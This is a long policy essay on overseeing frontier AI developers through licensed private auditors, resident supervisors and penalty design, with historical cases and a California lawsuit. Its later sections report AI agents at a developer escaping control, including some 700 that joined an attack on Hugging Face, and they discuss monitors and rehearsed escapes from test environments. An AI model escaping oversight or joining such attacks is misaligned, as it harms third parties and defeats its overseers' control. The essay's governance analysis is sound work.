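The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names an organisation called Fathom as the source of the bill. Dean Ball was a fellow there when he published a more ambitious version of the bill's idea, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He proposed that a government commission license several private bodies, each with its own safety standards. A developer could join any of them, or none. Each body would audit its members once a year and certify those that met its standards. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that customers caused by misusing its models, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. The commission would review the private bodies periodically and could revoke their licences.

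Ball argues for private bodies partly because he expects them to write and enforce rules more cheaply than an agency could and to adopt new technology sooner, including AI systems that monitor other AI systems. Specialists in frontier AI would have a smaller information gap to close than general officials. Several bodies could serve different kinds of developer and try out different methods. He also doubts that Congress would fund a good regulator. He cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, which lacked the money and computer systems to enforce export controls on AI chips properly, although both parties supported the controls.

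A single regulator would also attract lobbying from outside the AI industry. Ball worries that lawyers, teachers, doctors and media companies would press it to slow down products that threaten their work. Such lobbying is likely, but it isn't clearly a reason to prefer private bodies, because the commission that licenses them would face it too. Both the regulator and the commission would also depend on the same legislators for money, though the commission would need less.

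The most serious objection is that private bodies would compete for members by being lenient. Ball answers that the commission could revoke a lenient body's licence, and every developer it had certified would then lose its protection from lawsuits. Careful companies would therefore avoid a body with a reputation for leniency.

The threat of losing its licence is more likely to keep an auditor honest if it has many clients. Suppose all clients are equally profitable, and one will leave unless it gets a clean report. An honest auditor loses that client. If the auditor gives in, it keeps the client, but with probability q officials find out and revoke its licence, and it loses all n clients. Giving in therefore loses q × n clients on average, so honesty is more profitable only if q is greater than 1/n. With 20 clients, the chance of discovery has to be above 5%. With two, which is realistic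 because there are so few frontier developers, officials would have to catch more than half of all lenient reports. If officials looked only after an accident with a 1% chance of happening, an auditor would need more than 100 clients before honesty was more profitable. The commission's routine reviews would therefore matter more than its power to punish.

California kept the licensed bodies but dropped the protection from lawsuits, so a lenient audit can't shield a developer there. However, developers now have less reason to use such a body, and little to lose if the state later revokes its license, so Ball's solution to lenient auditing no longer works in California.

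### The Gujarat trial

There is good evidence on whether auditors go easy on clients who choose and pay them. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) provides the best of it, reporting a two-year randomised trial run with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Since 1996 a court order had required the state's more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visited each plant in three seasons, measured its pollution and sent the results to the regulator. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and fresh certification every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off firms for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants and auditors said that a report could cost as little as $200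 to $300, which was less than the cost of taking the measurements, so some auditors were presumably making up their results.

The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. According to 3ie, which funds evaluations of development programmes, 233 randomly chosen plants joined the new system and the rest carried on as before. The new system changed four things.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
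- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee, high enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
- Independent technical agencies rechecked a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. Auditors knew the odds but not the dates.
- In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the rechecks.

To find out how accurate the old system was, the researchers sent the same agencies to a random sample of the other plants near the end of the second year. Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported that a plant met the pollution limit. Many of these false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention. Under the new system, the rate of false reports was 23 percentage points lower, at about 6%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully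 under the new one, so the improvement came from the system and not from better auditors.

Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit visit, a separate survey found that their average pollution was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, a measure of how much readings vary from plant to plant. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most. Gujarat's regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants risked the most from an accurate report.

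Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as one package, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. They found some evidence, outside the randomised comparison, that paying for accuracy itself helped. They caution that the results may not apply to other industries or countries, but they cite studies of credit ratings with similar findings. One compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake.

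Gujarat's old system is closer to Illinois's law, because in both the company chooses and pays the auditor. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The act's audit clause does not provide for rechecks or limit how long an auditor may serve the same developer.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The auditors in Gujarat worked for separate firms, but from 2009 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) authorised a unit of Boeing's own employees to approve parts of the company's designs on its behalf. The argument for this was the same one Ball makes for private bodies. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft, and the FAA could not afford to hire enough people who did.

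The 737 MAX had new software that pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The software relied on one sensor at a time. During development, Boeing made it more powerful and extended it to low speeds, but key FAA officials did not fully understand the revised software. False sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

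An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about the software to judge Boeing's work independently. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to the software and considered the result catastrophic. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test and did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the authorised employees who answered said they had felt undue pressure. Congress has since required the FAA to approve the employees who act for it and barred manufacturers from interfering with their work.

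Boeing's unit was less independent than any outside auditor would be, so the case exaggerates the conflict of interest that Illinois will face. The case is a better example of how delegation affects the regulator. The FAA had relied on Boeing's engineers for so much of the work that its own staff could not tell when something important was missing. A state agency that only licenses auditors and reads their summaries could end up in the same position. To avoid this, it needs its own technical staff to repeat a few audits each year, even if it also places permanent supervisors inside the largest developers.

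### What carries over to frontier AI

The payment arrangement would carry over most easily. A levy of 0.05% of revenue would raise $20 million a year from Example Lab alone, twice the annual budget of the American government's testing centre. Officials could pay auditors from the fund and assign them at random, so that a developer could not dismiss one for being strict. The pool would be small because only a handful of auditors are qualified and some already work with developers. But random assignment would work almost as well with three auditors as with thirty, because the benefit comes from taking the choice away from the developer.

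Unlike the factories in Gujarat, AI developers can reasonably ask for some say in who audits them, because an auditor may see methods worth billions to a rival. Officials could let a developer reject an assigned auditor once, for a stated security reason, and publish that it had done so.

Rechecks would work only for some findings. A second team can confirm whether a monitor ran on a given test, when an alert arrived, or whether a report contains the risk tiers promised in the framework. But the adequacy of a safeguard is a judgment rather than a measurement, and two honest teams might disagree about it. Rechecks also depend on the evidence being kept. Illinois lets a developer restrict auditors from copying or keeping material, which protects its secrets but could leave nothing for a second team to examine. The law could instead require the developer to keep a sealed copy of everything the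 auditor saw, including the version of the model the auditor tested.

The fall in pollution in Gujarat is the hardest result to reproduce with AI developers. Gujarat's regulator often punished plants when it had evidence of a violation, so accurate reports changed what managers expected to pay. DLA Piper gives Illinois's maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a repeat, while Example Lab saves $350 million by skipping a test. Accurate audits would still inform officials and the public of the violation, but the fine alone would not deter the company. The effect would also be hard to measure. Gujarat had 473 plants and pollution that engineers could measure at any time, while there are perhaps ten frontier developers and the worst accidents may never happen during a trial.

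Officials could have spotted the trouble in Gujarat without an experiment, because audit fees were lower than the cost of the work and readings clustered just below the limit. They can look for similar signs in AI audits, and should recheck test scores that repeatedly fall just short of the level that triggers costly safeguards, as well as developers that change auditors after a critical report. Illinois requires the audit report to list the auditor's staff and methods but not its fee or hours, so officials should ask for those too. They could learn very little from a clean report if two people spent a week on the yearly audit of a company the size of Example Lab.

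## Placing permanent supervisors over a developer

An auditor who visits Example Lab every January learns little about what the company does in June, but supervisors stay all year. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, defines supervision as a combination of two powers. Officials have standing access to a company's private information, so they can read internal documents, sit in on meetings and question employees without first opening an investigation. They also have discretion over how to act on what they learn, from giving informal advice to delaying a product or starting formal enforcement. They need the access to know when to act, and the discretion to intervene when they see an accident developing.

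Since September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to admit "embedded evaluators", who have some of a supervisor's access but none of the authority. Anthropic cites bank supervision as a model. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue that Anthropic's plan leaves out features that make bank supervision work. A bank cannot stop paying a supervisor it dislikes, and the supervisor can escalate from questions to warnings to orders, and ultimately freeze a product or block a dividend. Rosenbacke and colleagues would judge any arrangement by who can dismiss the supervisor and who pays the supervisor's pension. They think developers could begin with a contract and a law could follow, as in American banking, where New York's clearing house examined its member banks before the country had a central bank.

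### When supervision is justified

Supervisors hold real power, often with little outside scrutiny, so Wills argues that governments should use them only where necessary. *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers*, his longer paper, sets three conditions for using them: no other form of regulation can achieve the goal, the goal matters more than the danger of giving officials discretion, and supervision could succeed. He argues that frontier AI meets all three, and proposes a law that would forbid developers to train models above a compute threshold unless they accept supervision.

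The claim that nothing else would work is partly a forecast, because governments have barely tried the alternatives. California's SB 53 is less than a year old, and Illinois's audits don't start until 2028. But those laws depend on events such as a release, a reportable incident or a yearly deadline, and a model in internal use can become more dangerous without any of them. Wills expects supervisors to learn about a developer's unannounced gains in capability and to see how it uses its own AI tools. The case for supervision is weaker for released models, which customers and researchers can study.

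Wills concedes that many of the most serious risks are still speculative, but he considers this a reason to prefer supervision, since officials can watch, build expertise and hold off on rigid rules until evidence of danger appears. This argument responds better to the worry about needless burdens than to the worry that officials will abuse their discretion. During Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department, for example, a supervisor who answered to the president could have punished the company with months of document requests, and outsiders might never have known.

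Wharton professors Conti-Brown and Werbach (2026) recommended bank-style supervision of AI companies in the *Wall Street Journal* and suggested partly protecting the supervisors from political pressure. According to A Plebe's Site's *Experts Everywhere* (2026), a hostile blog post that quotes their article, the Senate would confirm the leaders and the president could remove them, but the expert staff would be insulated from daily political pressure. The staff would still depend on leaders whom the president could replace to protect them.

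Permanent supervisors could tell the public whether a developer manages its risks carefully, but they could not certify that its models are safe. Bank supervisors can check whether a bank holds enough capital to absorb its losses, but nobody has an equivalent figure for the safety of a model. Supervisors could still find out whether monitors run on every test, how quickly staff respond to alerts and who may stop a run. These checks need no scientific breakthrough, and they cover most of what went wrong at OpenAI in July. Supervision is therefore a much better remedy for corporate irresponsibility than for technical opacity.

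### What banks and nuclear plants do

In 2014 the US Federal Reserve assigned a team of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest bank holding companies, the parent companies of the biggest banks. Each team got to know its company's systems and managers. According to Conti-Brown and Vanatta's *Risk, Discretion, and Bank Supervision*, banks still control day-to-day risk management, while the government keeps control of the risk that remains.

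The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives its resident inspectors offices at America's 54 nuclear power plants. They walk round the site, read the control room's logs and attend the operator's meetings. Physical presence matters at a plant because a leaking pipe may not appear in any database. It matters less in banking, and British bank supervisors mostly work from their own offices. Frontier AI is closer to banking, since supervisors could read alerts, test results and staff messages from anywhere over a secure connection. They would need to be on site mainly to work with a model's weights, which should not leave the building.

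The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) describes three levels of bank supervision. Automated checks cover routine requirements, continuous monitoring relies on the bank's own risk reports, and full examinations cover the greatest risks. The highly structured format of full examinations makes it hard for examiners to cut corners, but the examinations are slow and need many staff.

At Example Lab, the automated level could be a daily feed that lists every training run and test in which a model used tools, and shows whether a monitor was on and how long staff took to answer each severe alert. Suppose one Monday the feed shows three runs without a monitor. A supervisor calls the manager responsible, who explains that engineers moved the runs to a new computer system. The supervisor asks for proof that the monitors now work there. On Wednesday two supervisors attend the meeting where managers decide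 whether 500 more engineers may use an unreleased model, and ask what evidence persuaded them. Once a month the supervisors talk privately with employees they have chosen themselves.

Each quarter the team examines one subject in depth, such as whether an agent could escape from its test environment. Six people might spend eight weeks reading the records and rehearsing an escape. If supervisors do the same examination at all five leading developers, they can see which company differs from the rest. They can also tell Example Lab, without naming anyone, about a safer method that others use. Wills expects such sharing to be one of supervision's earliest benefits.

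Supervisors should resolve most problems by talking with the company. If that fails, they write to the company with a deadline, then go to its directors, then issue a formal order. Rosenbacke and colleagues estimate that bank supervisors use the lower steps a thousand times for every use of the highest, though companies take the lower steps seriously only if they believe supervisors would use the higher ones.

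Permanent supervisors at OpenAI would have had several chances to ask questions before July's attack. They might have failed to connect the warnings of May, June and early July, as the leaders of OpenAI's own response failed to do. But they would have had no stake in resuming the test, and could have asked for an explanation of each warning before the test restarted.

### What five developers would cost

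The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) counts roughly five frontier labs in the United States. At the Federal Reserve's 2014 staffing ratio, these labs would need 75 to 100 dedicated supervisors. Supervising banks took more people than that ratio suggests, because other agencies also had examiners at the same banks. The estimates below therefore add specialists in testing, security and law who would work across all five labs. The cost per person includes benefits and office space. Every figure except the size of the teams is an assumption.

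| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisors for each developer | 15 | 20 | 20 |
| Shared specialists | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| Total staff | 100 | 150 | 200 |
| Yearly cost per person | $300,000 | $400,000 | $1 million |
| Computing and secure offices | $20 million | $40 million | $100 million |
| Total yearly cost | $50 million | $100 million | $300 million |
| Cost for each developer | $10 million | $20 million | $60 million |

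The middle estimate is ten times the yearly budget of the American government's AI testing centre, but only 0.05% of Example Lab's revenue. Society gains $250 million each time Example Lab tests a release properly instead of skipping the test. If the company makes one such release a year, supervision costing $20 million pays for itself if it raises the chance of a proper test by eight percentage points. Even at $60 million, an increase of 24 points would be enough.

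Recruiting supervisors is harder than funding them. The high estimate allows $1 million a person because developers compete for the same people, and even that might not attract the developers' best researchers. Wills hopes that the chance to serve the public and make important decisions will make up some of the difference.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Supervisors with access and authority can still fail to act. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 and put much of its customers' deposits into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. On 9 March 2023 customers withdrew more than $40 billion, and regulators closed the bank the next day.

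The Federal Reserve published a review of its own supervision that April. It blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not grasped how vulnerable the bank had become as it grew, and had not done enough to make it fix the problems they did find. When the bank failed, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors had spent more than seven months preparing an agreement requiring the bank to correct its risk management, but had not delivered it. Staff told the reviewers about pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. Between 2016 and 2022, the Federal Reserve's supervisory staff had shrunk by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%.

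Tarullo (2026), a former Federal Reserve governor, cautions that people can blame almost any bank failure partly on supervision, because Congress has never specified how safe supervisors should make banks. That is a fair warning against hindsight, but the 31 findings were the supervisors' own judgement at the time. Switzerland had a similar failure in the same month, when Credit Suisse collapsed over a weekend. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that the Swiss regulator, FINMA, had voiced concerns about the bank for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest.

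A seven-month delay would be worse in AI. At METR's latest rate, the length of task that models can handle would almost quadruple in that time, so the agreement would be based on an outdated picture of the company. Every finding should therefore have a deadline. If the developer misses it, the matter should automatically go to the next step unless a senior official signs a written reason for waiting. Officials can then spot the Silicon Valley Bank problem early by tracking whether the number of overdue findings is rising.

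### How supervision goes wrong

Companies decide much of what their supervisors see. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by one of its offices, although dozens of federal examiners worked at the bank. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left the portfolio's results out of its routine reports and answered questions with blanket assurances. The examiners had also failed to follow up when the office repeatedly broke its risk limits.

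OpenAI agreed terms with four organisations in November for its embedded evaluator programme, which restricts the evaluators' work. An outside researcher quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) says that only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read the company's internal messages. One of the four, Apollo Research, must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it without prior approval. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask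 to meet other staff, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement.

Employees may also be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them blamed their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that explanation. One of the two said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Supervisors should suspect that a company is managing what they see if every request goes through one office, if they always meet the same few managers, or if the reports never contain bad news. The remedy is to give supervisors a legal right to read raw logs and messages and to interview anyone without the company present.

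Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates, is a greater danger for supervisors than for officials who apply fixed rules. Supervisors have more discretion, use it mostly in private, and work with the same company staff every day. Some may hope for a much better-paid job at the company, and others may come to share its outlook.

That shared outlook can do harm without any bribe or job offer. In 2001 NRC staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio for an inspection by the end of the year, then let the plant run until February. The inspection found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football into the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had delayed largely to spare the operator the cost of an early shutdown. Congress's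 auditors found that NRC inspectors had known about signs of corrosion but had not recognised their importance. An AI supervisor could likewise put off action to spare the developer money, or overlook a warning that no one yet knew how to read. Officials can look for capture by comparing a team's draft findings with its final ones, and by checking how often the team has disagreed with its company in the past year.

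Supervisors may also gradually take on subjects that have little to do with severe risks, such as copyright or bias. Wills worries that this would add to the burden on companies and distract officials from the worst dangers. Others worry that supervisors will focus too narrowly on severe risks. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology urged the European Commission not to spend all its supervisory resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. Both concerns are reasonable, and the legislature should list the risks that supervisors cover and give the others to another agency. A count of information requests by subject would show whether supervisors are keeping to the list.

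Supervisors who hold a company's secrets are a target for hackers. In 2025 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises America's national banks, disclosed that hackers had been reading its staff's email for well over a year, including messages about the condition of banks. Some large banks then cut back what they sent it electronically. A developer could do the same after a leak, and its supervisors would lose information they need. Leaks are one of the main objections in the blog post attacking Conti-Brown and Werbach's proposal, and the objection is strong. Supervisors can reduce the danger by reading the most sensitive material at the company, keeping few copies and recording who opens each file. They do not need the weights or the full training method to find out whether a monitor was running.

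Arbitrary decisions are hard for outsiders to detect because supervisors keep so much confidential. In 2014 the economist Sumit Agarwal and three colleagues published a study of American banks that federal and state supervisors take turns examining on a fixed schedule. Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors, although both applied the same rules to the same banks. The states' leniency was associated with higher rates of bank failure. If two AI developers with similar faults receive very different demands, officials should have to explain why.

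### Which safeguards have evidence

Agarwal's results are also the best evidence for using a second examination team. A schedule decided who examined each bank, and the bank had no say, so the researchers could see how much the outcome depended on the supervisor. The factory trial in Gujarat also supports this safeguard, because independent rechecks were part of the package that made audits there more truthful. An AI supervisor could ask a separate team to repeat one examination at each developer every year without seeing the first team's conclusions.

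Rotating supervisors, for example every five years, could plausibly make them less lenient, but the evidence is weaker. Gujarat already limited how long an auditor could serve the same factory, and its audits were still unreliable, so a time limit does little when other incentives push towards leniency. Rotation also loses supervisors' knowledge of the company, which takes longer to rebuild when the technology is this hard to understand. Replacing a few people each year would lose less of that knowledge than replacing a whole team at once.

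The evidence for cooling-off periods is mixed. American law already bars senior bank examiners from working for a bank for a year after they supervise it. But Agarwal and his colleagues found no sign that the hope of a job explained the states' leniency. Another study, by three of the same four researchers, found that more regulators left for private jobs when enforcement was strict, which suggests that banks pay for expertise more than for past favours. A long ban would also put off AI researchers who might otherwise spend two years in government. Barring supervisors for about a year from joining the company they supervised seems a fair compromise.

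Publishing the reasons for a supervisor's decisions would help outsiders notice leniency and bias, but nobody has tested this properly because bank supervisors have long worked in secret. A supervisor could publish a short account of each formal decision after a delay, with trade secrets removed. It could also publish the number of findings, how long each stayed open and how many the company disputed.

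Funding a regulator through fees on the industry works well only if companies cannot choose their regulator. The Office of Thrift Supervision, a federal agency that supervised savings banks, got its money from fees on the banks it oversaw, and the largest, Washington Mutual, provided more than a tenth of its revenue. Companies could move to it from a stricter regulator by changing their legal form, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007. Washington Mutual failed in 2008, and Congress later abolished the agency. The NRC also gets most of its money from fees, but a nuclear plant can't choose another regulator.

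The AI industry prefers a supervisor modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers under federal supervision. Thomas (2026) suggested in April that the government regulate AI through such a body. Google adopted the structure, and Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy report that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar body in July. It could offer higher salaries than a government agency, which would help with recruitment. But if a few developers supplied all its money, each would have more influence over it than any one of FINRA's thousands of members has over FINRA. The government should set the fees by law, choose most of the directors and make membership compulsory.

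### The staff available now

The European Commission's AI Office has powers fairly close to supervision, though it must justify each formal request. It can demand documents, test models and, during investigations, interview company staff, according to Fortune (2026). tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* reports that the office is also in informal talks with most providers of the most advanced models.

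It has too few people to use these powers continuously. Its AI safety unit, which covers the most capable models, had 36 staff when it received its enforcement powers in August, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Other counts range from about 35 to just over 40. Fortune reported that the EU was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies, but that number is so close to the unit's size that it may refer to the existing staff. In September the *New York Times* still counted about 40, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). At the Federal Reserve's ratio, 40 people could cover two or three developers, and the unit is responsible for Chinese companies as well as American ones.

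The wider AI Office has more than 140 staff, but Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that most of them work on other matters. Dagens PS estimates that the most powerful models probably require more than 150 staff, and blames rigid EU pay scales for slow hiring. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025. The office is losing people to another government as well as to companies: Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* found that at least two left for Britain's AI Security Institute in a single year.

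New York's office starts work on 1 January 2027 within the state's Department of Financial Services. Government Technology describes its job as assessing large developers and reporting every year. Without an independent way to check what companies submit, the office will fall well short of the standing access Wills describes.

The New York Department of Financial Services already supervises banks and insurers. It told legislators that it had tripled the staff of its virtual currency team, issued 11 pieces of guidance and collected more than $200 million through enforcement. Although this is the department's own account, it shows that a state agency can build a specialist team in a new field. Even ten people could not watch five developers all year, but they could ask all five the same question each quarter and compare the answers. The first question could be whether a monitor ran on every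 test in which a model used tools.

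## Setting fines, orders and the power to stop a model

Supervisors may discover that Example Lab skipped a test, but the company will change its habits only if discovery costs it more than the test would have. The economist Gary Becker stated the condition in *Crime and Punishment* (1968), which treats breaking the law as a gamble. Someone who cares only about money will obey if

chance of paying the penalty × size of the penalty > gain from breaking the law

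The left-hand side is the expected penalty. Most fines that frontier developers now face fail this test by a wide margin, though raising them is not always the best remedy.

### How large a fine has to be

Example Lab gains $290 million by skipping its test. The fine needed to cancel this gain depends on how likely the company is to pay it.

| Chance of paying | Fine needed | Share of yearly revenue |
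|---|---|---|
| 100% | $290 million | 0.7% |
| 50% | $580 million | 1.5% |
| 24% | $1.2 billion | 3% |
| 10% | $2.9 billion | 7% |
| 1% | $29 billion | 73% |

The maximum fine under California's SB 53 is too low for even the first row. The law caps fines at $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can enforce it, according to O’Melveny's *California Enacts First-of-its-Kind AI Safety Regulation* (2025). The state would have to prove 290 separate violations to cancel the gain from one skipped test. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to an analysis for the California Assembly, but that would also have been too low.

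The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be $1.2 billion for Example Lab, enough to deter the company if it expects at least a one-in-four chance of paying it. But regulators rarely impose the maximum. EU data protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover, yet the record fine, the €1.2 billion that Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in 2023, was about 1% of Meta's revenue the year before. A 1% fine would cost Example Lab $400 million and deter it only if it expected a more than 72% chance of paying.

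Technical opacity lowers that chance at several points. Officials have to discover the breach, prove it, and then impose the full fine instead of settling for less. The AI Act also allows a fine only if the developer acted intentionally or negligently, so a company can argue that nobody could have known. If the chances are 50% for discovery, 60% for proof and 50% for the full fine, the combined chance is 15%. The EU's maximum fine then gives an expected penalty of $180 million, which is $110 million too little.

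Legislators could close that gap by raising the maximum to about 4.8% of turnover. Or they could leave the fine unchanged and require developers to keep tamper-proof logs of every test and give supervisors access to them. If that raised the chances of discovery and proof to 80% each, the overall chance would be 32% and the expected penalty $384 million. The percentages are invented, but better detection can substitute for a larger fine.

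Becker, by contrast, saw a case for rare but very heavy penalties, because detection costs money and a fine costs almost nothing to collect. This approach suits frontier AI poorly. A company may be unable to pay $29 billion, and a judge may refuse to impose it for one skipped test. Officials who don't fully understand a model will also sometimes punish the wrong company, and a larger fine makes that mistake worse. Heavy fines also give companies more reason to hide evidence or avoid creating it. A developer that keeps no logs should therefore face at least the penalty for the breach that the logs might have revealed.

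The economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell showed in 1994 that officials can offer a lower fine for confession and lose almost no deterrence. For example, a company that expects a 15% chance of paying $1.2 billion has an expected fine of $180 million, so it should prefer a certain fine of $170 million. Officials also learn about the breach without having to look for it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can similarly waive much of the penalty for a company that finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and repairs the damage, but it can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law.

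PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations* describes RAISE Act 2.0, a bill from New York legislators that would fine companies up to $1 million a day for a first violation and $3 million a day for later ones. Daily fines encourage companies to fix violations quickly. But Example Lab could release its model on time, test it over the following month, pay $30 million for a first violation, and still avoid the $300 million that a delay would cost. Each day of delay would cost the company $10 million, so a daily fine below roughly that amount works like a fee for releasing early.

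The bill would also make a senior officer certify the company's filings, which may do more than the fines to make companies comply. The managers who decide to skip a test don't pay the company's fine, and some may earn a bonus for releasing early. American law has required chief executives to certify their companies' accounts since 2002, with up to 20 years in prison for wilfully certifying false ones. A similar duty for safety reports would need care, because an officer can honestly certify that a monitor ran but not that a model is safe.

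### What inspections and fines achieve

Environmental enforcement offers the best evidence on whether companies respond to penalties as Becker's condition predicts. Wayne Gray and Jay Shimshack's 2011 review of the research found that inspections and penalties reduced later violations, both at the targeted plants and at others that had only heard about the enforcement. In a 2005 study of American pulp and paper mills, Shimshack and Michael Ward estimated that one additional fine cut violations across the state by about two-thirds the following year. Most of the reduction came from mills that had not been fined but had learnt that the regulator was willing to punish. Shimshack and Ward detected no effect from enforcement without fines.

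Inspections are less effective when they have few consequences. The team that ran the audit trial in Gujarat also worked with the state's regulator to double the rate of inspections at randomly chosen factories, and reported in 2018 that compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's own inspections, which targeted the factories it suspected most, cut pollution about three times as much per visit as the extra ones. Even so, the researchers found that the regulator knew too little about which plants polluted heavily, and that better measurement would have reduced pollution further.

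For frontier AI, this supports putting inspectors where the danger is greatest, such as at tests of the strongest models with safeguards switched off. It also suggests that the first substantial fine will matter more than its size alone implies, because every other developer will revise its estimate of the chance of being fined. The comparison is limited, though, because paper mills break pollution rules often enough for researchers to count the violations, and a state has many mills. There are about five leading American AI developers, so nobody could separate the effect of a fine from everything else that happened that year.

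### California's case against OpenAI

The first large enforcement case over a loss of control began on 16 November 2026, when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI's foundation and its operating company in San Francisco. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. It alleges that the company removed protections during training and testing, broke its internal policies, and continued despite signs that its agents had escaped. The state calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable".

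One claim uses California's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state argues that OpenAI misled the public by promising strict control and constant oversight of its tests. This is probably its stronger claim, because a court can compare those promises with the company's logs without deciding what a safe model is.

The other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine against conduct that harms a whole community. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*, the state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. Courts have disagreed about how broadly the doctrine applies. California courts let public authorities use it against lead paint makers, who settled for $305 million in 2019, but Oklahoma's highest court rejected its use against an opioid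 manufacturer in 2021. The state will also have to explain exactly what was unsafe, because testing a model without its filters serves a purpose, unlike testing it without monitors.

Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but IBTimes UK cautions that these are losses of control that OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI learnt of its loss of control only when Hugging Face told it. According to OpenAI's technical report, staff found stolen credentials while following up an internal alert, so the court may have to decide which account is right.

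The state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. What that adds up to depends on what counts as a violation.

| If the court counts | Violations | Penalty from two defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Each reported loss of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Each agent that joined the attack | 700 | $3.5 million |
| Each of 58,000 customers whom OpenAI misled | 58,000 | $290 million |

The last row is hypothetical, but California courts have counted violations this way. In 2022 an appeals court upheld a $302 million penalty against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. An old consumer law could therefore cost a developer far more than SB 53 if the state can show that false assurances reached many people.

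The state also asks for disgorgement, which would make OpenAI give up any profit from the alleged misconduct. Disgorgement cannot deter on its own. If Example Lab had a one-in-four chance of having to hand back its $290 million, it would still keep three-quarters of it on average. The profit is also hard to calculate for a research model that OpenAI never intended to sell.

A court order to change OpenAI's practices could matter more than a fine, because it would apply to the next test. The judge would need someone able to check compliance. Volkswagen's plea agreement after its emissions fraud put an independent monitor inside the company for three years, and a similar monitor would give California some of the access that its statute does not provide.

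OpenAI's spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards. This defence could also hurt OpenAI in court, since a problem known to every laboratory is easier to foresee. But it raises a fair concern about incentives. Bonta can cite 80 incidents only because OpenAI counted them and told him, and a rival that kept no count would have given him less to use.

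OpenAI was only partly open, though. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that the company answered its subpoenas with published information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. A court could encourage disclosure by reducing the penalty for incidents the company reported in full and increasing it for those it withheld.

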